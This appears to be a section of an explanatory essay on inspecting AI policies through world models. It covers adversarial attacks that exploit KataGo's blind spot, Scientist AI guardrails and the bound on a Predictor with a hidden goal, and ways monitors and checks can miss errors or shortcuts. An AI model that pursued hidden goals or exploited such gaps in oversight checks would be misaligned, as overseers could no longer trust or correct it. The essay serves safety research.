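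### A correct model with a faulty planner

In chess and Go, the rules are an exact world model, so any mistake must come from somewhere else. AlphaZero's search relies on the network's evaluations whenever it stops before the end of the game. If the network misjudges a kind of position and the search doesn't look far enough ahead to find the refutation, the search will repeat the misjudgement and make it seem better supported. Leela's network and search shared a mistake of this kind in one chess ending.

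Training can preserve such a mistake. The program learns to evaluate positions by playing against itself. If it wrongly evaluates a group of stones as safe, neither side will attack the group, and the games will contain no evidence that it was in danger. The network and the search will still agree, but their agreement isn't evidence that they are right, because the search relies on the network's evaluations.

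Superhuman Go programs turned out to have a weakness of this kind. Starting in 2022, researchers trained opponents to beat KataGo, a leading open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. These opponents were weak enough for amateurs to beat, but they could lead KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, which it treated as safe until it was too late to save. A strong amateur learned to win this way without a computer's help. Giving KataGo more time to search reduced the losses but didn't eliminate them.

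KataGo's developers and other researchers then tried to fix the weakness by training the program on positions from the attack, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and trying a different kind of network. These defences helped against the attacks they were designed for, but newly trained attackers could still beat the program. A student distilled from KataGo's search would probably learn the weakness too, and neither a high rate of agreement with the search nor a strong rating against ordinary opponents would reveal it.

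Robot planners can also misjudge their options. In *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied Cosmos Policy, a single network that proposes actions, predicts their results and estimates their value. In a simulated kitchen, it proposed eight actions at a time and used its value estimates to choose one. Its choices succeeded 1.66 percentage points less often than random picks from the same eight.

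In 82% of the situations every candidate had the same outcome, so a better judge could gain little. Even a selector given the outcomes in advance beat random choice by only 1.40 points, which could be chance, so the result doesn't show that planning fails in general. It does show that an explanation such as "the robot chose this action because it had the highest predicted value" can be true without giving any reason to think the choice was good.

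### What makes a check independent

A check adds evidence to the extent that it would not repeat the errors of what it checks. Rerunning KataGo's search with the same network is therefore a weak check on that network. An endgame tablebase provides a strong check because it is computed backwards from finished games, without using the network's evaluations.

Several checkers help only if they make different mistakes. Schwoebel and colleagues ran 30 programs on a set of test cases, producing 900 results, and flagged each result that disagreed with the majority. This caught every error and raised no false alarms. They caution that the method fails if all the programs share a misunderstanding. This happened in Aguilar Martín's experiments, where all 120 programs written from the incomplete rules left out the same rule, so a majority vote would not have flagged the omission.

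The choice of test cases matters as much as the choice of checker. Aguilar Martín built a game called Beacon to show this. Two players each have a secret type, 0 or 1, and each must make eight safe moves that depend on it. Any other move loses immediately. The survivors then try to guess each other's type, which the earlier moves have revealed. Players who know the rules always reach this last stage, but random players reach it only once in 65,536 games.

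Aguilar Martín planted an error in a program for the game so that it inferred the wrong type in the last stage. In 2,000 random games, 8,156 comparisons with the truth revealed no mistakes, yet a planner using the program lost all 1,200 of its games. Replacing one of the random games with a game between competent players exposed the error. The competent players planned their moves using the true game. If they had used the program under test, its mistakes could have led them away from the states where it was wrong.

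Beacon is an artificial case, and the remedy needs a trusted model for comparison. Many practical settings have no such model, which is why someone is building one. A tester may then have to use records of skilled people at work, or run the planner in the real environment and compare each prediction with what happens.

Even the environment used as the reference can be faulty. Liu and colleagues found that their kitchen simulator sometimes gave the robot scrambled camera images without reporting an error. This was rare when the policy acted directly, but much more common when the system used extra computation for planning. A careless tester could have blamed the planner for failures caused by the images, or concluded that the policy was better than the planner it was supposed to imitate.

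### Which side is wrong?

When a policy and its planner choose different actions, it is tempting to treat the planner as the answer key. A better approach is to look for errors in the planner and the model first:

1. Confirm that both received the same correct input. The scrambled kitchen images would fail at this stage.
2. Keep the model fixed and improve the planning, with a longer search, a different way of evaluating positions or an exact solution if one exists. If the planner's choice changes to match the policy's, the original planner was probably at fault. This is what happened in the chess ending where a longer search came to agree with Leela's network on a winning pawn advance.
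3. Try both actions in the real environment, or in the most trustworthy substitute, and compare the results with the model's predictions. If the predictions are wrong in a way that affects the choice, the model needs correcting before it can judge the policy.
4. If the model's predictions hold up and better planning still favours the planner's action, the policy is probably wrong. Its regret in the model then measures the size of the mistake.

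In the third step, comparing predictions can take far fewer trials than comparing rewards. At the junction, the true average reward is 4 for the left door and 5 for the right, but the left door's rewards vary so much that a tester would need about 1,300 tries to detect the difference reliably. The faulty model puts the left door's chance of loss at 1 in 100. At that rate, three or more losses would occur in 50 tries only about 1.4% of the time, but the real door produces that many about 89% of the time. So 50 tries will usually expose the model's mistake.

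To settle a disagreement without staging collisions, an aviation authority can break the model's prediction into parts and compare the predicted turn rates, pilot delays and sensor errors with records of ordinary flights. Those records will contain few close encounters, so the authority also needs tests of how pilots and aircraft behave in situations where the system would give an alert.

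## Would an AI built around an explicit world model be open to inspection?

Engineers designed most of the systems in the earlier sections to perform well, and inspectors had to work out afterwards what they could learn about the policy from the world model. Some researchers want to design an AI for inspection from the start. The best-known proposal is *Scientist AI*, described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). It would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals of its own. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates how much harm another AI's proposed action might do.

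The system has two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what, in statements people can read. A neural network, called the *inference machine*, estimates probabilities, such as how likely an action is to cause harm. It learns largely from examples the world model generates, so it resembles a cached policy, except that it outputs probabilities instead of actions.

### Short theories and readable theories

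The world model gives each theory a probability proportional to its prior times its likelihood. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data if the theory is true. The prior halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. If two theories fit the data equally well but the second takes 3 more bits, the first is 2³ = 8 times as probable, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. If the first predicts that an action is harmless and the second predicts a 90% chance of harm, the average weighted by these probabilities is a 1/9 × 90% = 10% chance of harm. A system that used only the first theory would report no risk.

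Averaging over every possible theory would take far too long, and some questions are hard to answer even within one theory. It may be easy to estimate how likely rain is to wet the grass, but estimating the chance of rain from wet grass means weighing every other possible cause, such as sprinklers. Methods that search through the possibilities after a question is asked, such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, can be slow and can get stuck among one group of explanations. Bengio and colleagues therefore choose amortized inference, which trains a neural network in advance to approximate the answers. They compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page although playing well takes a large network.

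They expect people to be able to read the theories. The prior favours short theories, the likelihood favours accurate ones, and limited computing power favours those that need little computation. Human scientists work under similar pressures and have arrived at concise causal mechanisms written in mathematics or ordinary language. A Scientist AI's theory would be a network of such mechanisms, each with only a few variables.

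But a short theory can still be hard to understand, as a very short computer program often is. A theory's length also depends on the language it is written in, and Bengio and colleagues leave that choice open. In fields where nobody has found a compact theory, the system could use one that contains the parameters of a specialised neural network, though they regard this as a last resort. So far, researchers have used these inference methods only for narrow subjects with short theories.

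The theories also aren't fully independent of the network. Computing a theory's likelihood exactly often takes too much computation, so the system may use the inference machine to estimate it. Theories whose consequences are hard to work out will then tend to lose probability. Bengio and colleagues consider this a benefit because it would lead the system to use chemistry for large molecules instead of intractable quantum physics. However, the network's mistakes can then affect which theories keep a high probability. Agreement between the theories and the network's answers is therefore weaker evidence than if the theories had come from elsewhere, much as KataGo's search is a weak check on the network it relies on.

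### The physicist's intuition

Even if people can read the theories, the inference machine may still be opaque. Bengio and colleagues write that its quick answer to a question "will generally remain uninterpretable". They compare it to a physicist who knows the causal mechanism behind flowing water but also makes fast, useful predictions that she may not be able to put into words. They propose letting people question the system, which would first summarize its reasons and then give more detail about any part on request.

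Suppose the physicist steps back from a fountain just before a gust blows water over the spot where she stood. Afterwards she can show from the equations that the water would have reached her, and a student can ask her to justify every line. Her derivation shows that she was right to step back, but her intuition may have relied on something else, such as the sound of the wind. More questions would improve the derivation without revealing what her intuition relied on. The same is true of an inference machine that produces its explanation after its answer.

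Questioning can still catch mistakes. If the quick answer puts the chance of harm at 2% and a detailed explanation leads to 30%, at least one of them is wrong. Bengio and colleagues also want the statements in an explanation to be coherent, which they would measure by the probability that all of them are true together. Ordinary written reasoning from a language model doesn't have to pass such a test. But even a coherent explanation might have had no influence on the quick answer. The surest way to give it influence is to compute the answer from the explanation.

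### LawZero's later design

Bengio's organisation, LawZero, has since moved in this direction. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a *generator* that proposes hypotheses and an *estimator* that estimates their probability. Only the estimator has to be neutral, because it evaluates whatever arguments the generator produces. They expect this to make goals harder to hide, since predictions would have to pass through causal statements that people can inspect.

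They also change the training data. A sentence from the internet enters the data as a record that a particular source wrote it, and the system separately estimates whether the sentence is true. If someone flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, the system would learn more about the people making the claim but would not necessarily rate the claim as likely to be true.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal version, in which a Predictor estimates probabilities and an Explainer proposes statements. The Predictor can answer directly, or it can average its answer over a small set of the Explainer's statements and show the user those statements.

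Suppose someone asks whether the right door is the better choice at the junction with two doors. The Explainer proposes the statement "the left door is risky", and the Predictor gives it a probability of 0.8. The Predictor puts the chance that right is better at 0.95 if the statement is true and 0.10 if it is false. The combined answer is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78. If the Predictor's direct answer was 0.5, the two answers conflict and someone should investigate. A tester can also change the statement to "the left door is safe" and check whether the answer changes as it should.

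This is better than an explanation written after the fact, because the statement's probability is part of the calculation. It also avoids the problem with the maze-solving networks, whose written searches didn't have to play any part in producing the path. But nobody can read how the network produces the three probabilities. If it has learned to estimate risk from a door's paint, it will label every red door risky, and the explanation would describe the arithmetic correctly but leave out the shortcut. The shortcut would at least produce a specific claim, "this door is risky", which someone could check against the door's record.

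Small errors could also add up over a long explanation. Suppose a conclusion needs ten steps, each with a 90% probability given the steps before it. The conclusion then has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the Predictor slightly overrates each step, at 95%, it gives the conclusion a probability of about 60%, though no single step looks badly wrong. Bengio and colleagues reply that training penalises inconsistent probabilities, and that a dangerous Predictor's errors would have to stay coordinated across many questions.

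The more general problem is *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a network to report information it has learned when nobody can supply examples of the right reports. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio suggests having the system express unobserved causes in natural language, so that people can ask about them. The 2026 paper describes this as only a partial solution, because the network could contain information that never appears in any statement.

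### A safety argument that doesn't depend on reading the network

Because inspection could miss something, Bengio and colleagues also argue for safety based on how the Predictor is trained. Training never rewards it for what happens after someone receives its answer, a property they call *consequence invariance*. A guardrail also withholds any answer for which the Predictor estimates too high a risk of harm. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system gives no prediction.

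The guardrail would fail if the Predictor consistently underestimated harm. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the probability that training produces such a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised networks at any level of training error. *C* limits how much training can increase that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the bound would be one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both numbers to be small, but the proof doesn't supply their values for a real network.

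The bound also measures danger by the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign given the training data. It doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal, or unintended errors caused by too little data or computing power. So it addresses the worry that a Predictor might pursue a hidden goal, but it doesn't show that the Predictor's world model is right.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* doubts that the method would work, and argues that a successful Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as an agent. The designers would address this by keeping any agency the system needs in separate, ordinary code that people can audit. Their safety result doesn't cover agents built on the Predictor, so that code would need its own safety case.

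These papers are mainly about design and theory. The 2026 safety paper lists requirements for converting the training data but doesn't give a finished algorithm. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues said the work was under way, and LawZero later wrote that the proposal's assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which will help the organization train and evaluate core components at scale.

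One experiment described on LawZero's *Research* page tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's activations at one sentence, then asked the model to identify that sentence. All the models could do this easily, often with perfect accuracy, which suggests that networks can report some facts about their own internal state. An equivalent test for Scientist AI would change the probability of one of the Explainer's statements and check whether the final answer changes by the right amount.

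### Checking one path at a time

Even if people can read every theory, they need to know whether the network gives each one the right probability. Computing the exact probability requires a sum over all possible theories, which the network is designed to avoid. *Generative flow networks*, or GFlowNets, which are among the methods the 2025 proposal would use for approximate inference, allow a partial check.

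A GFlowNet builds an object one piece at a time, and training aims to make it produce each object with a probability proportional to that object's *reward*. The object could be a molecule, with a reward for binding to a target protein, or a theory, with its prior times its likelihood as the reward. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, introduced a condition that holds on every path if the probabilities are correct:

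*Z* × *P*(path) = *R*(*x*) × *B*(path | *x*)

*P*(path) is the probability that the sampler makes the choices along this path, *x* is the object at the end, and *R*(*x*) is its reward. *Z* is a single learned number that should equal the total reward of all objects. When the sampler can build an object in several ways, *B* divides the object's reward among those paths. If an object has a reward of 3 and two equally weighted paths, and *Z* is 4, each path should have a probability of 3 × 0.5 / 4 = 0.375. The training error for a path is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the left side to the right side, so it is zero when the two sides match.

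Suppose only one path leads to each object, so *B* is always 1. The sampler has found one object with a reward of 3 and another with a reward of 1. It produces them with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and it has learned *Z* = 4. Since 4 × 0.75 = 3 and 4 × 0.25 = 1, both errors are zero. An inspector can confirm this with two multiplications, without adding up the rewards of every possible object.

Now suppose there is also an object C, with a reward of 4, that the sampler has never visited. The true total reward is then 8.

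| Object | Reward | Correct probability | Sampler's probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C (not visited) | 4 | 0.5 | about 0.000001 | about 191 |

The sampler misses half the probability, yet the error is zero on every path it has visited. The error on the path to C is very large, but the sampler would take that path only about once in a million attempts. Whitammer and colleagues prove that the sampler is correct if the error is zero on *all* complete paths. Zero error on the visited paths shows only that A and B have the right probabilities relative to each other.

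If these objects were theories, the gap could cause a guardrail to fail. Suppose A and B predict that an action is safe, while C predicts certain harm. The correct estimate of the risk is 50%, but the sampler's estimate is practically zero. An inspector could read each theory they were shown and see no sign that C was missing.

Bengio and colleagues recognised this problem in 2025. They compare training to a visually impaired person searching for all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter. The searcher can't be sure of finding them all without visiting every spot. They suggest giving the system every existing scientific theory to evaluate, so that it doesn't miss one that humans have already proposed. For smaller errors in theories it has found, they would estimate the network's uncertainty and make the guardrail stricter. These estimates help much less with a theory that the network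 has never found.

### How well trained samplers do

Samplers also make errors on objects they do visit. In *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*, Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023) used biological design tasks small enough to list every object, so they could compare the sampler's output with the correct distribution of rewards. The samplers produced low-reward objects too often. The samplers' average reward rose very slowly towards the correct average, and in some cases had not reached it after tens of thousands of rounds of training.

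Shen and colleagues also cite an earlier molecule experiment in which the log of the sampling probability rose by only 0.58 for each unit increase in the log of the reward, when it should have risen by 1. A molecule with ten times the reward of another was therefore sampled only about 3.8 times as often, instead of ten times. A Scientist AI with the same fault would give weak theories too much weight.

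Some common tests wouldn't detect this fault. If researchers check only whether objects with higher rewards have higher probabilities, a sampler with a slope of 0.58 can get a perfect score. Shen and colleagues note that users often don't know the correct average reward, so they may not notice that their sampler is oversampling poor objects. Changes to the training method helped considerably, improving efficiency up to tenfold on some tasks.

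Missed regions remained a problem in 2026. Samplers usually explore by taking an occasional random step. Suppose a good object lies at the end of ten choices that the sampler would almost never make. If each choice has two options and the sampler steps at random 10% of the time, it makes each required choice about 5% of the time. Its chance of making all ten is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

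In *Avoid What You Know*, Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026) show a sampler that puts most of its probability on one high-reward region and too little on a more distant one. They train a second sampler to look for rewarding objects that the first produces too rarely, then train the first on what the second finds. This method found diverse, high-reward objects much faster than earlier methods. But their proof that the second sampler works also requires zero error on every path, so it can't guarantee that the search is complete.

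### Problems with known answers

Statisticians have a different check, which Sean Talts and colleagues named *simulation-based calibration* in 2018. It uses the world model to generate problems together with their answers. For the chance of loss behind a risky door, it could work like this:

1. Draw a chance of loss at random from the prior.
2. Simulate the results of 20 visits to a door with that chance.
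3. Give the network only the results, and have it draw nine plausible values for the chance of loss.
4. Record where the true value ranks among the nine, from lowest to highest. There are ten possible places.

If the network's inference is exact, the true value is equally likely to take any of the ten places, so in 1,000 repetitions it should take each place about 100 times. If the true value is lowest 200 times and highest 200 times, it falls outside the network's range too often, so the network is overconfident. If it lands near the middle too often, the network is underconfident.

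For yes-or-no questions, the tester can compare probabilities with frequencies. If the network gives a 10% chance of harm in each of 10,000 simulated cases, about 1,000 should be harmful, give or take 60 or so. A count of 1,300 would be clear evidence that the network underestimates the risk. The tester doesn't have to compute an exact probability for any case. The check suits Scientist AI because its world model already has to generate simulated examples for training.

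Passing the ranking test isn't enough, though. A network that ignored the visits and always drew its values from the prior would pass, because the true values came from the prior too. A network that relies on paint would also pass if paint and risk always go together in the simulation. Because the simulation comes from the world model, the test can't show whether that model is right about real doors.

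The test may also miss a theory like C. Suppose C takes 20 more bits to write down than a simple rival, so its prior probability is about one in a million. Strong evidence could still raise its probability to one half, but 10,000 simulations from the prior have only about a 1% chance of including C. Testers can deliberately add complicated theories, but only ones somebody has thought of. They also have to draw theories from the prior rather than from the trained sampler, which would leave out the ones it has missed.

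### A new policy in a model that people understand

Scientist AI trains its world model and its inference machine together. A plan raised in discussion of Thane Ruthenis's work on interpreting world models would separate the two stages. AI tools would first help people build a world model that they understand. Engineers would then discard the tools and train a new policy from scratch inside the model, with no direct access to real data, so everything the policy learned about the world would come from simulations whose rules people had read. Engineers could also define the policy's goals using concepts from the model, or change the model before training began.

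But people can understand a world model without understanding a policy trained on it, as the designers of ACAS Xu found. The student at the junction could have learned to follow the paint in a simulation that its builders understood perfectly.

The plan's advantage is that the builders control everything the policy experiences. They can randomise the colours of the simulated doors so that colour no longer predicts risk. The model also gives them a complete list of features, so they can vary each one in turn without guessing which might become a shortcut. This works only if people can build a detailed enough model and still understand it. If they leave out something important to keep the model readable, the policy will first encounter it in the real world.

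### Proving that a policy is safe in the model

Another approach is to verify the policy without requiring people to understand it. *Guaranteed Safe AI*, which David Dalrymple and colleagues described in 2024, combines a world model with a specification of acceptable outcomes and a verifier. The verifier is meant to prove that the AI will meet the specification in the model, or at least to prove an upper limit on the probability that it won't. The ACAS Xu proofs are a small example of this approach, which is intended for much more general systems.

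Critics worry that a learned world model may fail in the unfamiliar situations where people need the guarantee. Defenders reply that a situation can be new to the policy but not to the model. For example, a network can learn the rules of chess much more easily than learn to play well. Testers could measure how often it gets the rules wrong, then try to prove that a chess policy can't lose within a certain number of moves under the learned rules. The proof would cover strategies that no human tester had thought of. While the policy was running, a monitor could compare the model's predictions with events and switch to a safe mode at the first contradiction.

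The chess example supports the defenders' general point, but a low error rate gives less protection than it seems to. In the game Beacon, one rarely sampled error was enough to lose every game. A monitor helps only if it detects a wrong prediction before harm occurs. It may do so in time for a chemical process that drifts over several hours, but not for two aircraft a few seconds apart.

The world model also has to represent whatever the specification mentions. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that many learned models leave out operating assumptions and safety limits. For example, a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but engineers also need to know how safety changes when visibility drops or a sensor deteriorates. Guaranteed Safe AI would require engineers to write down the safety limits, and Zou's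 point suggests that a large part of the work will be building a model that can express them.

### Unpacking what the policy reads

Paul Christiano's work on *amplification* includes another way to keep people involved. A person with AI assistants breaks a hard question into easier ones, and their messages form a large tree that represents facts about the world. Reading the whole tree before every decision would take too long, so a network learns to compress it. The policy acts on the compressed version, which an overseer can unpack to judge the decision.

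Suppose a translation system receives a compressed note about the word "consideration" in a contract. When the overseer unpacks the note, they find a legal definition and several examples showing that the word means something given in exchange for a promise. The overseer can then reward the right translation, even if they didn't already know the legal meaning.

A sceptic could object that the finished translator might be just as opaque as a network trained directly on pairs of sentences. Unpacking the note shows what information the translator received, but not whether it used the definition or just recognised the look of a contract. A tester could check this by changing the definition, compressing the note again and seeing whether the translation changes. The compression might also have lost a detail the overseer needs. Supporters can answer that the main purpose is better supervision. An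 overseer who sees the relevant facts can penalise more of the policy's mistakes in training, including those that come from shortcuts.

### Planning without distillation

Engineers could also avoid the problem by not distilling the planner. A record of its comparison would then both justify the choice and explain what caused it, as with the planner at the junction, but only if the planner used the world model alone. AlphaZero's search, for example, also uses network evaluations, and nobody can read those in the same way.

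The main drawback is speed. The teacher in the driving study took almost five times as long to plan as its student. For the broad questions that Scientist AI should answer, searching through explanations each time could take far longer and still miss some important ones.

Engineers can save time by planning only for some decisions. If the car ran the student (64 milliseconds) every time and the teacher (312 milliseconds) for 5% of decisions, the average planning time would be 64 + 0.05 × 312, or about 80 milliseconds. The slowest decisions would still take 376 milliseconds if the two ran one after the other. The 2025 Scientist AI proposal also includes a mixed approach, in which extra computation refines the network's first answer.

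A mixed system needs a rule for when to plan. It would be better to call the planner whenever the world model predicts that an available action could lead to a large loss than to call it when the policy is unsure. At the unpainted risky door, the student goes left with high confidence, so a rule based on uncertainty would not call the planner. The world model predicts a possible loss of 50 there, so a rule based on loss would call the planner, which would go right.
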